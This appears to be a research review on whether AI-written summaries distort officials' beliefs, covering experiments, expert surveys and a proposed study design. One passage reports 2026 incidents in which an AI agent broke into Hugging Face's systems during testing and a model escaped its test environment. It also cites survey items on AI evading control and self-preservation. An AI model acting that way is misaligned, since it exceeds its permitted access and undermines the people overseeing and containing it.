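Labels that say only that a model wrote the text may make readers more likely to act on one-sided summaries. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes an experiment with review summaries that were either balanced or only positive. On balanced summaries, an AI label made customers more likely to book an appointment with a dealer but less likely to buy. On positive-only summaries, which readers should discount, the pattern reversed and the label increased purchases. The finding needs confirmation, because Holtz, in *Information Disclosure and AI*, names the study's statistical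 inference as a main area for improvement.

In *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, Petrova (2025) reports that politically biased chatbots swayed people in an experiment regardless of their party, and that users' knowledge of AI may reduce the effect. To establish that training officials would help, researchers would have to assign the training at random, because people who already understand AI may differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues found that search summaries had more influence, on several outcomes, on people who generally trusted AI to be accurate.

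### Two opposing advocates

Another possible protection is to show readers the best case on each side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, and that answer was correct half of the time. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session. The table shows how often their answers were correct in 448 sessions of each kind.

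| Participants | Two advocates: before → after | Single adviser: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Skeptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

After hearing two advocates, participants were right about 10 percentage points more often than after hearing one. Most of that advantage came from people with mainstream views, who became less accurate after hearing a single advocate. They abandoned a correct answer in 23% of sessions with one advocate but in only 9% with two. Among skeptics, the difference was not statistically significant.

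Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Participants with one advocate scored 0.335, so their confidence was less informative than always reporting 50%. With two advocates they scored 0.231, which is only slightly better than that baseline.

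The comparison depends heavily on how often the single adviser is right. From the published session counts, participants ended with the correct answer 84% of the time when the adviser argued for it and 37% of the time when the adviser argued against it. If an adviser is right with probability q and people respond in the same way, their accuracy is

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

When q is about 0.7, this equals the 70% that participants reached with two advocates. A single adviser who is right more often than that would therefore serve readers better than a debate. When readers can't tell whether an adviser is reliable, hearing two advocates helps protect them from a bad one. Readers are usually in that position with a contested argument, although such an argument may have no agreed answer to score anyone against.

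Presenting both sides does not remove the influence of rhetoric. In an experiment with 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*) found that argumentative style could shift verdicts in AI debates about detective stories by 8.6 percentage points, and that speaking order also affected verdicts. This does not contradict Rahman and colleagues, because the detective experiment did not compare debate with a single adviser. A debate can be better than a single adviser and still favor the side that presents its case better or speaks first.

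An editor of a written brief on the approval dispute could give both sides the same length and plain style, and show half of the readers the opponents' case first. Neither experiment tested this format. It would also carry the risk Govers and colleagues found, that equal space can suggest equal support. Stating how many experts hold each view would correct that impression but might lead readers to adopt the majority view because it is the majority's, so the brief would also need to give the experts' reasons.

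### Lasting change, repeated reading and expert readers

The survey experiments measured opinions within minutes. Half of Xu and colleagues' participants finished the whole study, including the questions, in under five minutes. Shu and colleagues asked for opinions straight after each account, and DiGiuseppe and Robison did so after the conversation. A shift of a third of a point on a six-point scale may disappear by the next day or last long after the reader has forgotten its source. The difference matters for an official who votes three months after reading a brief.

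An adviser who uses the same model every day may read hundreds of summaries with the same slant. Small effects could add up, the adviser could learn to discount the slant, or contrary information from colleagues could offset its effect. Shu and colleagues' participants read two accounts with the same framing, but each was about a different event and had its own questions, so the experiment could not measure whether effects accumulate. A test would have to follow people for weeks and vary which model they used.

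These samples also provide little evidence about experts. Benefits-only search summaries had less influence on people who said they knew the topic well, which suggests that knowledge protects readers. The pattern did not hold for harms-only summaries, which clearly affected likely behavior among people with more than slight familiarity. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity after participants had read the summaries, so the reading may have affected the answers. Feeling familiar with raw milk is also much less than expertise. A specialist in AI security might notice a missing objection immediately, or might read less carefully than a newcomer when a summary agrees with a view the specialist has long held. Finding out requires experiments on officials and security professionals.

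## How officials and security professionals respond to evidence

No published study appears to have randomly assigned officials to read AI-written summaries and then measured whether their beliefs changed. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how policymakers react to research findings and from surveys of what security professionals think about AI. *PolicyStory* (2025) collected reactions to model-written summaries of Indian policy news. Almost all readers of the longer summaries said they had learned something new about the policy, and some wanted the summaries to cite their sources. This feedback does not show whether the summaries changed readers' minds or whether what they learned was correct.

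### How policymakers revise their beliefs

For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville ran experiments with 400 people, most at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as program officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers and aid-agency staff, labeled "practitioners" in the study. Vivalt and Coville note that more senior policymakers often lack time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like those in the study. The participants are therefore a good match for the staff who might ask a model for a summary and pass it on.

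In the main experiment, participants estimated how much a program, such as cash payments to families or free school meals, would raise school enrollment from 90%. They did this by assigning probabilities to a range of possible effects. They then saw invented results from two studies. Chance determined whether these included a result two percentage points better or two points worse than the participant expected, and whether the results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. A confidence interval is a range of effects that fit a study's data, so a wide one means the result is imprecise. Finally, participants estimated the effect again.

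The answers show how much weight, k, each person gave the new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

Someone who expected an effect of 2 points, saw a result of 4 and moved to 3 has a k of 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, k depends on how uncertain the old belief and the new result are:

k = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of result)

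Variance measures how spread out the possible values are. k should be 0.5 if the study's variance equals that of the reader's own belief, and 0.25 if it is three times as large.

Participants gave more weight to results that were better than they expected (good news) than to results that were worse (bad news). In one analysis, k was 0.17 higher after good news, so a result two points above expectations would move an estimate about a third of a point further than a result two points below. When Vivalt and Coville counted only people whose k was between 0 and 1, the gap fell to 0.08 and was no longer significant. Nearly half of the answers fell outside that range, because people overshot the evidence or moved away from it.

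The evidence that participants neglected confidence intervals is weaker. They adjusted less to the width of the intervals than Bayes' rule requires, but the difference was significant in only one of three analyses. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six typical studies, the two habits together would lead someone to expect an effect of 4.5 points instead of 4.1, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

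Participants did respond to uncertainty when money was at stake. In a separate task, 308 of them divided funds between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would be carried out. Those who saw wide confidence intervals around the results for cash payments allocated 8.4 percentage points less to that program and 5.7 points more to further research. For comparison, results that were one point better raised the program's share by 7.1 points.

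### Mayors who paid for research

The first experiment in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) involved 764 Brazilian municipal officials, almost half of them mayors. Each official estimated how much an early childhood program would improve children's test scores, then could spend lottery tickets to learn the result of a real study. On average, officials offered 45 of their 100 tickets, worth roughly $36.

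When officials learned a result, they gave it on average about a third of the weight and their earlier belief about two-thirds, but individuals differed widely. In 28% of cases, officials' recorded estimates didn't change, though some may have made changes too small for the answer scale to record.

Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials gave more weight to good news. The officials in Hjort's study judged real studies instead of invented ones, and most held or had been elected to political office, so both results may be right for their own settings. Neither experiment was precise enough to settle the question, so there's little basis yet for predicting that officials will believe an optimistic summary more readily than a pessimistic one.

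The officials offered about 9% more for large studies and gave their results more weight, though the increase in weight was smaller than Bayes' rule implies. They gave studies from Colombia and Jamaica no more weight than studies from the United States. They may have had good reasons for this, but it suggests that many officials would not notice if a summary left out a study's location and presented a local finding as a general one.

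Vivalt and Coville's follow-up experiment with 877 online workers also suggests that sample sizes are easier to use than confidence intervals. Someone following Bayes' rule would have paid 39.8 tokens for the most precise result and 4.9 for the least precise. The workers offered 22.4 and 17.4 when they saw confidence intervals, but 25.9 and 14.6 when they saw the equivalent sample sizes. Including the sample size in a summary ("a study of 123 children") may therefore convey doubt better than including the confidence interval, although nobody has tested this on officials reading summaries.

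Hjort and colleagues' second experiment measured what officials did. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those who came also received a printed policy brief. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% were sending such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised the chance by about 4 points.

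This is rare evidence that a short account of research can affect policy more than a year later. But the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and a trusted association of municipalities helped organize the session. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. This matters for AI summaries because *Sci2Pol* found that models sometimes add policy advice that is not in the source. If mayors were responding more to the recommendation than to the studies, an invented recommendation could be as influential as a real one.

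### Numbers, words and deleted hedges

If readers barely respond to stated uncertainty, a summary that deletes it may do little harm. Vivalt and Coville's main experiment gives this argument some support, but their funding task is evidence against it. A weak response to confidence intervals also wouldn't show that summaries can safely drop verbal hedges, because readers need some statistical knowledge to use a confidence interval and almost none to understand "may".

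Intelligence services rely heavily on words to communicate uncertainty. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, cites research showing that US analysts use probability words to express confidence in their conclusions. Canadian analysts resisted using numbers, partly because they feared these would mislead.

An experiment on the people who receive such assessments gives some reason to doubt this fear. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found that numerical probabilities made national security professionals less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. A summary that turns "a 30% chance" into "possible" might therefore make an official more willing to act, even though "possible" sounds more cautious. However, when the professionals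 made their own estimates, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task.

Words for probability can also carry advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probability, while numbers did the opposite. For example, "there is a chance the safeguard will hold" sounds like a reason to rely on the safeguard, and "it is doubtful the safeguard will hold" sounds like a reason not to, though both could describe a probability of 30%. If a model swapped one phrase for the other, the official would get different advice, but a measure of certainty alone might detect no distortion.

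Security officials have to distinguish how likely an event is from how confident analysts are in that estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, studied this distinction in experiments with 223 national security officials. If analysts say that an attack is likely but that their evidence is thin, a summary that reports only "an attack is likely" omits the warning about the evidence.

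### Officials compared with the public

National security officials tend to be overconfident in their judgments. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that statements these officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time. Friedman concludes that officials share biases common among the public. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

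Vivalt and Coville's comparison of policymakers with online workers supports the same conclusion. The policymakers' biases were not clearly different from the workers', and they shifted their beliefs about as far toward new evidence. Practitioners and researchers shifted less, as expected of people who knew more about the programs. Policymakers began with more optimistic and more certain beliefs than researchers, even though they said they were less familiar with the programs. The study included only about 80 policymakers, so it could have missed moderate differences.

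These results suggest that officials are open to some of the same influences that affected the public in the experiments on search summaries and AI-written history, but they don't show that the effects would be the same size. Both comparisons concern judgments about facts and statistics, whereas an official reading about a political dispute may have a party line, a professional reputation or a previous vote to defend.

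### What security professionals believe about AI

Researchers need to know what officials believe about AI before they can tell whether summaries shift those beliefs. The most detailed recent survey comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 national security practitioners and experts, collected between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

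| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains? | Median 2032; 80% expect it by 2035 |
| When will AI significantly surpass humans in all domains? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half ranged from 15 to 75%; 87% said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% said at least 10%; most gave lower figures |
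| Should AI policy favor speed or safety? | 38% balanced, 32% safety, 29% speed |

Answers on loss of control ranged widely, and many were near one end or the other, so the median describes few respondents well. A summary that reported only "33%" would hide this disagreement, which is as important as the number.

The sample may not represent the wider security community. IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and through suggestions from participants, and paid $150 to each person who finished. About 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important issue. A larger sample doesn't correct bias from who was invited or who chose to answer, although the foreword describes the sample size as designed to avoid bias in either direction.

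The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in the project. It also hosts the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the published method is unusually detailed. Even so, repeating the survey with a different sponsor and a broader sample would make the figures more convincing.

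According to the survey's executive summary, 61% of those who answered both relevant questions put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a concrete answer to both, so the 61% represents about 34 people. Respondents also answered in ranges, and 16% of the 56 chose the same range for both questions. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" twice might think the actual risk is 2% and the acceptable limit 4%. Only 45% of the 56 clearly judged the risk to be above their limit.

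As with the UK government's Copilot trial, the people presenting the results left out important qualifications. The foreword attributes the finding to "a majority of respondents" without mentioning that half of them had not answered both questions. At the launch event, one of the survey's authors overstated respondents' confidence about loss of control. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes her as saying that they were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years", but half of them put the probability at 33% or lower.

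For the survey report, the researchers also used language models to identify themes and disagreements in the written answers, then read all the answers themselves to check and refine the results. This is a sensible way to use a model on contested material, but the researchers don't report how often they had to correct its output.

Respondents expect AI to do more work of this kind. When asked where AI could most help national security, 73% chose intelligence analysis and early warning, second to cybersecurity at 78%. In written answers, many valued its ability to condense more material than analysts can read, but they also warned about errors and overreliance. Several worried that officials lacked the technical knowledge to judge whether companies' promotional claims were true.

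The survey closed just before a series of major incidents. On July 21, OpenAI reported that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. By August 6, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed incidents of their own, and WIRED had reported that a Chinese model had escaped its test environment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several of these incidents as a model breaking through its intended boundaries and acting against real systems. Security professionals answered the survey before they could take these events into account, so their estimates of loss of control may have risen since.

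### Belief change after a talk on AI extinction

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people's beliefs about AI risk taken immediately before and after an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. About 180 people attended the event, which was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. The results cover the 89 people whose answers could be matched across both surveys.

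For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The table groups the changes in their answers by how much they said they had known about the subject beforehand. The last row also includes one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
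|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| All | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The abstract correctly reports that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change sound larger than it was. Most people did not change their answers, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by 20 points because it moved from one range, 40 to 60%, into the next. A summary that repeated only the median would be faithful to the abstract but would give an official the wrong impression.

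The survey had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have answered differently the second time by chance. Others may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous. The two researchers were also the event's speaker and moderator. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce 29 increases and only 6 decreases, but social pressure could. A second audience, randomly assigned to hear a talk on another subject, would have separated some of these explanations.

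The differences by familiarity with the subject are more informative, though still tentative. Before the event, estimates did not vary significantly with familiarity. Afterward, newcomers' estimates were higher. Their confidence also rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs, but a persuasive one-sided case could also raise confidence.

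If the pattern holds for officials, a summary should most influence a legislator who is new to the subject and have less effect on someone like the IST respondents, nearly all of whom had worked on AI policy. The expert group is too small to establish that experts' answers shift in the opposite direction, since only two of its ten members changed theirs.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, a different group from the 111 people in the IST survey. Each read a randomly assigned text, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. The warnings had no significant effect on their opinions. However, only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so it could not have detected shifts as small as those found in most experiments on the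 public.

### Premises that divide AI experts

Field's survey is more useful as a guide to what a summary of the AI risk debate should contain. Field took common objections from 42 interviews with AI experts, turned them into statements and asked participants to rate each one. The last three columns of the table show average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

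| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
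| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The percentages are probably out of date, because AI has advanced quickly since the survey, but the list of premises should stay useful for longer. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and the respondents included about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship program.

The groups differ least on whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, and much more on whether people could always turn it off. If that pattern is right, a summary saying that "skeptics doubt AI will try to preserve itself" would misstate the disagreement. Many skeptics accept that it will, or are unsure, but still expect people to stay in control.

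Agreement on a conclusion can also hide disagreement about the reasons. In the same survey, 77% said technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% said such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Citing either figure alone would make experts sound more united than they are, and an official could use one to support regulation or the other to oppose it.

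Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises, but the evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with one central concept correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that the risks are overstated, and people who are already worried may read more about the subject. A summary that presented Field's explanation as a finding would give officials the partisan claim that skeptics just haven't done the reading.

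Naming the disputed premises would also help officials decide which new evidence should change their minds. The incidents of July and August 2026 are relevant to whether developers can contain and stop a model that misbehaves. They are much less relevant to whether existing methods can produce AGI, so someone who was skeptical because they doubted those methods could reasonably remain so.

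## How to measure whether AI summaries shift officials' beliefs

A research team could test experimentally whether AI summaries shift officials' beliefs. The team would have to choose the disputes, determine what each expert claims, and produce and score the summaries before recruiting anyone to read them.

### Choosing disputes and certifying the claims

A suitable dispute has a strong text on each side and concerns a question that officials can answer with a probability. One candidate is the argument between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, which both appeared in April 2025. The two teams jointly set out their positions in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to radically transform the world within a decade, with progress speeding up once AI automates AI research. The *AI as Normal Technology* team expects the kind of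 gradual improvement that earlier technologies brought.

That dispute is too broad for a single question, but the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* divides it into parts by contesting six of the other side's theses. These include the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can limit the risk by controlling AI systems, even if the systems' own goals are wrong. Each thesis could become a question. AI has changed a great deal since April 2025, so the authors should update their texts first.

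*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity needs a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable enough to manage advanced AI. For a dispute about security, the team could pair this paper with a text by a critic who thinks rivalry makes such an arrangement unworkable.

Next, each author certifies a short list of claims. For each claim, the author writes down how firmly they hold it, which cases it covers, the strongest objection to it, and their reply. The opposing author then confirms that they would make that objection. This list becomes the answer key for scoring the summaries and the readers.

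Authors may approve the list too readily if a model drafts it, though this would be quicker than having them write it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political propositions, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned those views into paragraphs. Participants could edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of them, mostly in minor ways. Some drafts may have needed no changes. Even so, having authors write the list unaided avoids the risk that they overlook a hedge the model has removed.

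Authors also have an interest in presenting their arguments well, so they might certify a list that is more cautious than their text. A specialist who belongs to neither side should compare each list with its text before anyone writes a summary.

### Producing and scoring the summaries

The team should generate summaries with several current models, using the kind of request staff normally make, and record each model's version and the date. Several experienced briefing writers should summarize the same texts at the same length without AI. The team should also generate podcasts with a widely used tool at its default settings.

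Each source needs many summaries because a model can summarize the same text well one time and badly the next. Suppose the effect on readers varies between summaries with a standard deviation of 4 points. If everyone reads the same summary, the estimated effect of a typical summary could easily be off by 4 points, however many people take part. With 20 summaries assigned at random, the typical error from this variation falls to 4 ÷ √20, or about 0.9 points.

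The team then scores every text for certainty distortion, balance (using argument graphs), framing drift and missing objections. It does this before any officials read the texts, so that it can't search for flaws to explain a result it already knows.

Model judges can do much of this work, but a panel of them provides less checking than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, a task similar to checking a summary against its source. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is

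effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the main test, the correlation between judges' errors (r) was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.1, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could not raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases. People also disagreed on many of the test items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

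Judges can also favor particular models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. People should therefore check a random sample of the scores for every pairing of judge and summarizing model.

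*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist of 45 questions for studies that use models as judges. It notes that researchers who use models to judge summaries rarely say what the summaries are for. Its questions about what the scoring criteria miss and whose values they reflect are especially useful for contested arguments.

### Assigning officials to texts

The team randomly assigns each official to one of five groups.

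| Group | What the group receives | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Both experts' texts in full | Sets the benchmark |
| Human summary | A summary by a briefing writer | Shows how far shortening alone changes beliefs |
| AI summary | A summary by a model, of the same length | Shows what the model adds to the effect of shortening |
| AI podcast | A podcast generated from the same texts | Shows the effect of the format, compared with the AI summary |
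| No text | Only the questions | Shows how far answers change because of news or repeated questions |

Reading time is harder to control here than in the search experiment by Xu and colleagues, because a full report takes much longer to read than its summary. If officials in the source group skim the report, their results won't show how the experts' argument affects someone who has read it.

The team should therefore give the source group enough protected time to finish. Adding a second source group with only ten minutes would let the team compare the summary with a quick skim, which may be what a busy official would otherwise do. The team should still count officials who stop early in their randomly assigned group, because those who finish a long report probably differ from those who don't.

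Researchers should tell all participants that a model wrote some of the texts, but not which ones. Identifying the model-written texts would mix the effect of the summary with the effect of its label.

### Questions before, after and weeks later

Officials answer the same questions before reading, directly afterward and about four weeks later. The questions cover four outcomes.

**Probability.** The official estimates the chance that a specific event will happen by a given date. The wording of the question can affect the estimate. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman gave security officials one of two opposite versions of a question, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. Half of the officials should therefore estimate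 the chance that something will happen and the other half the chance that it won't, and each official should keep the same version throughout. Friedman found similar biases whether officials answered in numbers or in words, which supports asking for numbers.

A summary that drops a hedge may make officials more confident in an estimate without changing the estimate itself. To measure confidence about a quantity, such as the year in which AI will reach some level of ability, the team can ask officials to spread 100 points over several ranges according to how likely they think each one is. Vivalt and Coville used this method with policymakers and call it the gold standard for measuring uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event, the team can ask officials how likely they would be to change their estimate by more than 10 percentage points after a week of study.

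**Policy preference.** Officials rate how strongly they support a specific measure, such as government approval before the release of advanced AI models. They could also choose which side's author they would invite to brief their office. If the invitation is real, the choice has consequences for them, so it may reflect their views more accurately than a rating.

Officials write down, from memory, the strongest objection to the view they now hold. Raters who don't know which text each official read compare the answers with the certified list of objections. The comparison can reveal the harm from a summary that omits an objection, even if no official's estimate changed.

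Asking questions before the reading can make the measured shift smaller, because people may stick to an answer they have already given. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* tested this by repeating six classic political science experiments with 13,163 US adults. Repeated questions made the effects consistently but only slightly smaller, and the gain in precision was large enough that the researchers still recommend them for many uses. If repeated questions shrank every group's shift by a tenth, a true distortion of 5 points would appear as 4.5.

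The follow-up shows whether a shift lasts. It also helps separate real changes of belief from answers in which an official repeats a number they have just read, such as "40%", without having thought about it.

### The source's effect as the benchmark

A good summary of a strong argument should change some minds, so the shift in belief after reading a summary should be compared with the shift the source itself causes, not with zero. Suppose officials estimate the chance that attackers will use an advanced AI model to cause a major power cut within five years. Their average estimate starts at 30%, and it stays at 30% in the group that reads nothing.

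| Group | Average afterward | Shift | Difference from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 36% | +6 | – |
| Human summary | 38% | +8 | +2 |
| AI summary | 41% | +11 | +5 |

The distortion from summarizing is

distortion = average after the summary − average after the source

For the AI summary, this difference is 41 − 36 = 5 points. A human summary also produces a difference of 2 points, perhaps because any short text leaves out qualifications. An office that replaced its briefing writer with the model would add the other 3 points.

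A benchmark of zero shift would attribute all 11 points to the model, although 6 of them come from the experts' own arguments. A dull summary that left everyone at 30% would get a perfect score, even though it failed to convey the evidence that changed the beliefs of the source's readers.

Averages can also hide distortion. If an AI summary moved half of its readers to 46% and the other half to 26%, the average would be 36%, the same as for readers of the source. The team should compare the whole spread of answers and report separately on officials who initially supported the policy and those who opposed it.

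This benchmark measures whether a summary has the same effect as its source, not whether the resulting belief is correct. If both experts exaggerate the danger, an AI summary that tones down their claims will count as distorting, even if it leaves officials with a more accurate estimate. The experiment can't show which estimate is more accurate until it is known whether the event happened.

### How many officials the study needs

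Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number needed in each of two groups is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

If the standard deviation (SD) of the changes in people's beliefs is 20 points, detecting a distortion of 5 points takes 2 × 7.85 × 400 ÷ 25, or about 251 people per group. The five groups would need 1,255 people in total. If a quarter of them skipped the follow-up, the team would have to start with about 335 per group.

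The standard deviation of 20 points is an assumption that a pilot should check. If it were 25, each group would need about 392 people. Detecting the 3-point difference between the AI summary and the human one would take about 698 per group, even with a standard deviation of 20. Comparing recall of objections may take fewer people. If 60% of the source group and 45% of the AI summary group could state the best objection, about 170 per group would be enough.

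Few studies of officials have been that large. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one previous study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials. Vivalt and Coville approached officials during breaks at workshops, and 162 of the 526 eligible people completed the survey.

Friedman did much better, surveying 1,894 officials. Four military education programs ran the surveys as part of their core teaching, and in return each participant received personal feedback on their judgment. In most cohorts, more than 90% of officials took part. But they were available for only one survey, so a follow-up weeks later would need a new arrangement with the programs.

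IST's survey of security professionals had roughly 110 respondents. An experiment that split that many people into two groups of 55 could reliably detect only differences of about 10.7 points or more, which is more than twice the distortion in the example.

A small sample goes further if each official judges several disputes. Suppose 111 people each judge four, reading the sources for two and AI summaries for the other two. Each person then serves as their own comparison, which removes differences between people who change their minds easily and people who rarely do. If a person's changes on any two topics have a correlation of 0.2, then

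detectable difference = 2.80 × √(SD² × (1 − 0.2) ÷ people)

This gives 2.80 × √(320 ÷ 111), or about 4.8 points. To detect a 5-point difference, the team would need about 101 people, instead of the 502 needed with two separate groups. They would need about 279 for the 3-point comparison between AI and human summaries. The team has to randomize which disputes each official reads in which form, so that an unusually persuasive pair of experts doesn't count in favor of one format.

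The saving comes with a risk called carryover, in which the first reading changes how people respond to the next. An official who starts with two slanted summaries might read the next texts more suspiciously, while one who starts with the sources might not. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that carryover is harmless if it is equal on average for both orders. If it is unequal, combining the two rounds gives

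estimate = true effect + half the difference in carryover

A difference of 2 points would therefore make the estimate wrong by 1 point, and recruiting more people would not correct it.

Many researchers test for carryover and combine the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang advise against this because the test is weak. They took data from an experiment on support for welfare spending and added an artificial carryover of 0.20 points on a three-point scale to one of the two orders. The test failed to detect it. They recommend explaining in advance why carryover should be about equal, then reporting how large a difference would overturn the result.

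In the example with 111 people, a measured distortion of 5 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 8.3 points. A carryover difference of just over 3.3 points in the wrong direction would make the result statistically insignificant. The first two disputes alone would still form a valid experiment without any carryover from one format to the other, but it could reliably detect only distortions of about 8.2 points or more.

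### Errors that many readers share

Even a distortion of a few points can matter when a hundred officials rely on the same tool, because many of their mistakes will be the same. Officials often misread reports on their own too, but those mistakes differ and largely cancel out in the group's average.

If each reader's error has the same typical size and any two readers' errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of the average of n readers, as a multiple of one reader's, is

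√((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

For 100 readers with independent errors, this is √(1 ÷ 100), or 0.1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it is √(60.4 ÷ 100), or 0.78. The committee or department as a whole would be almost as wrong as a single member, and by Kohli's formula its 100 readers would count as fewer than two independent ones.

The 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation among officials. The actual value would depend on how many officials used the same tool and what else they read. Using tools from different companies might not lower it much. Kim and colleagues compared 20 models' scores for job applicants' résumés with human scores and found that the models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

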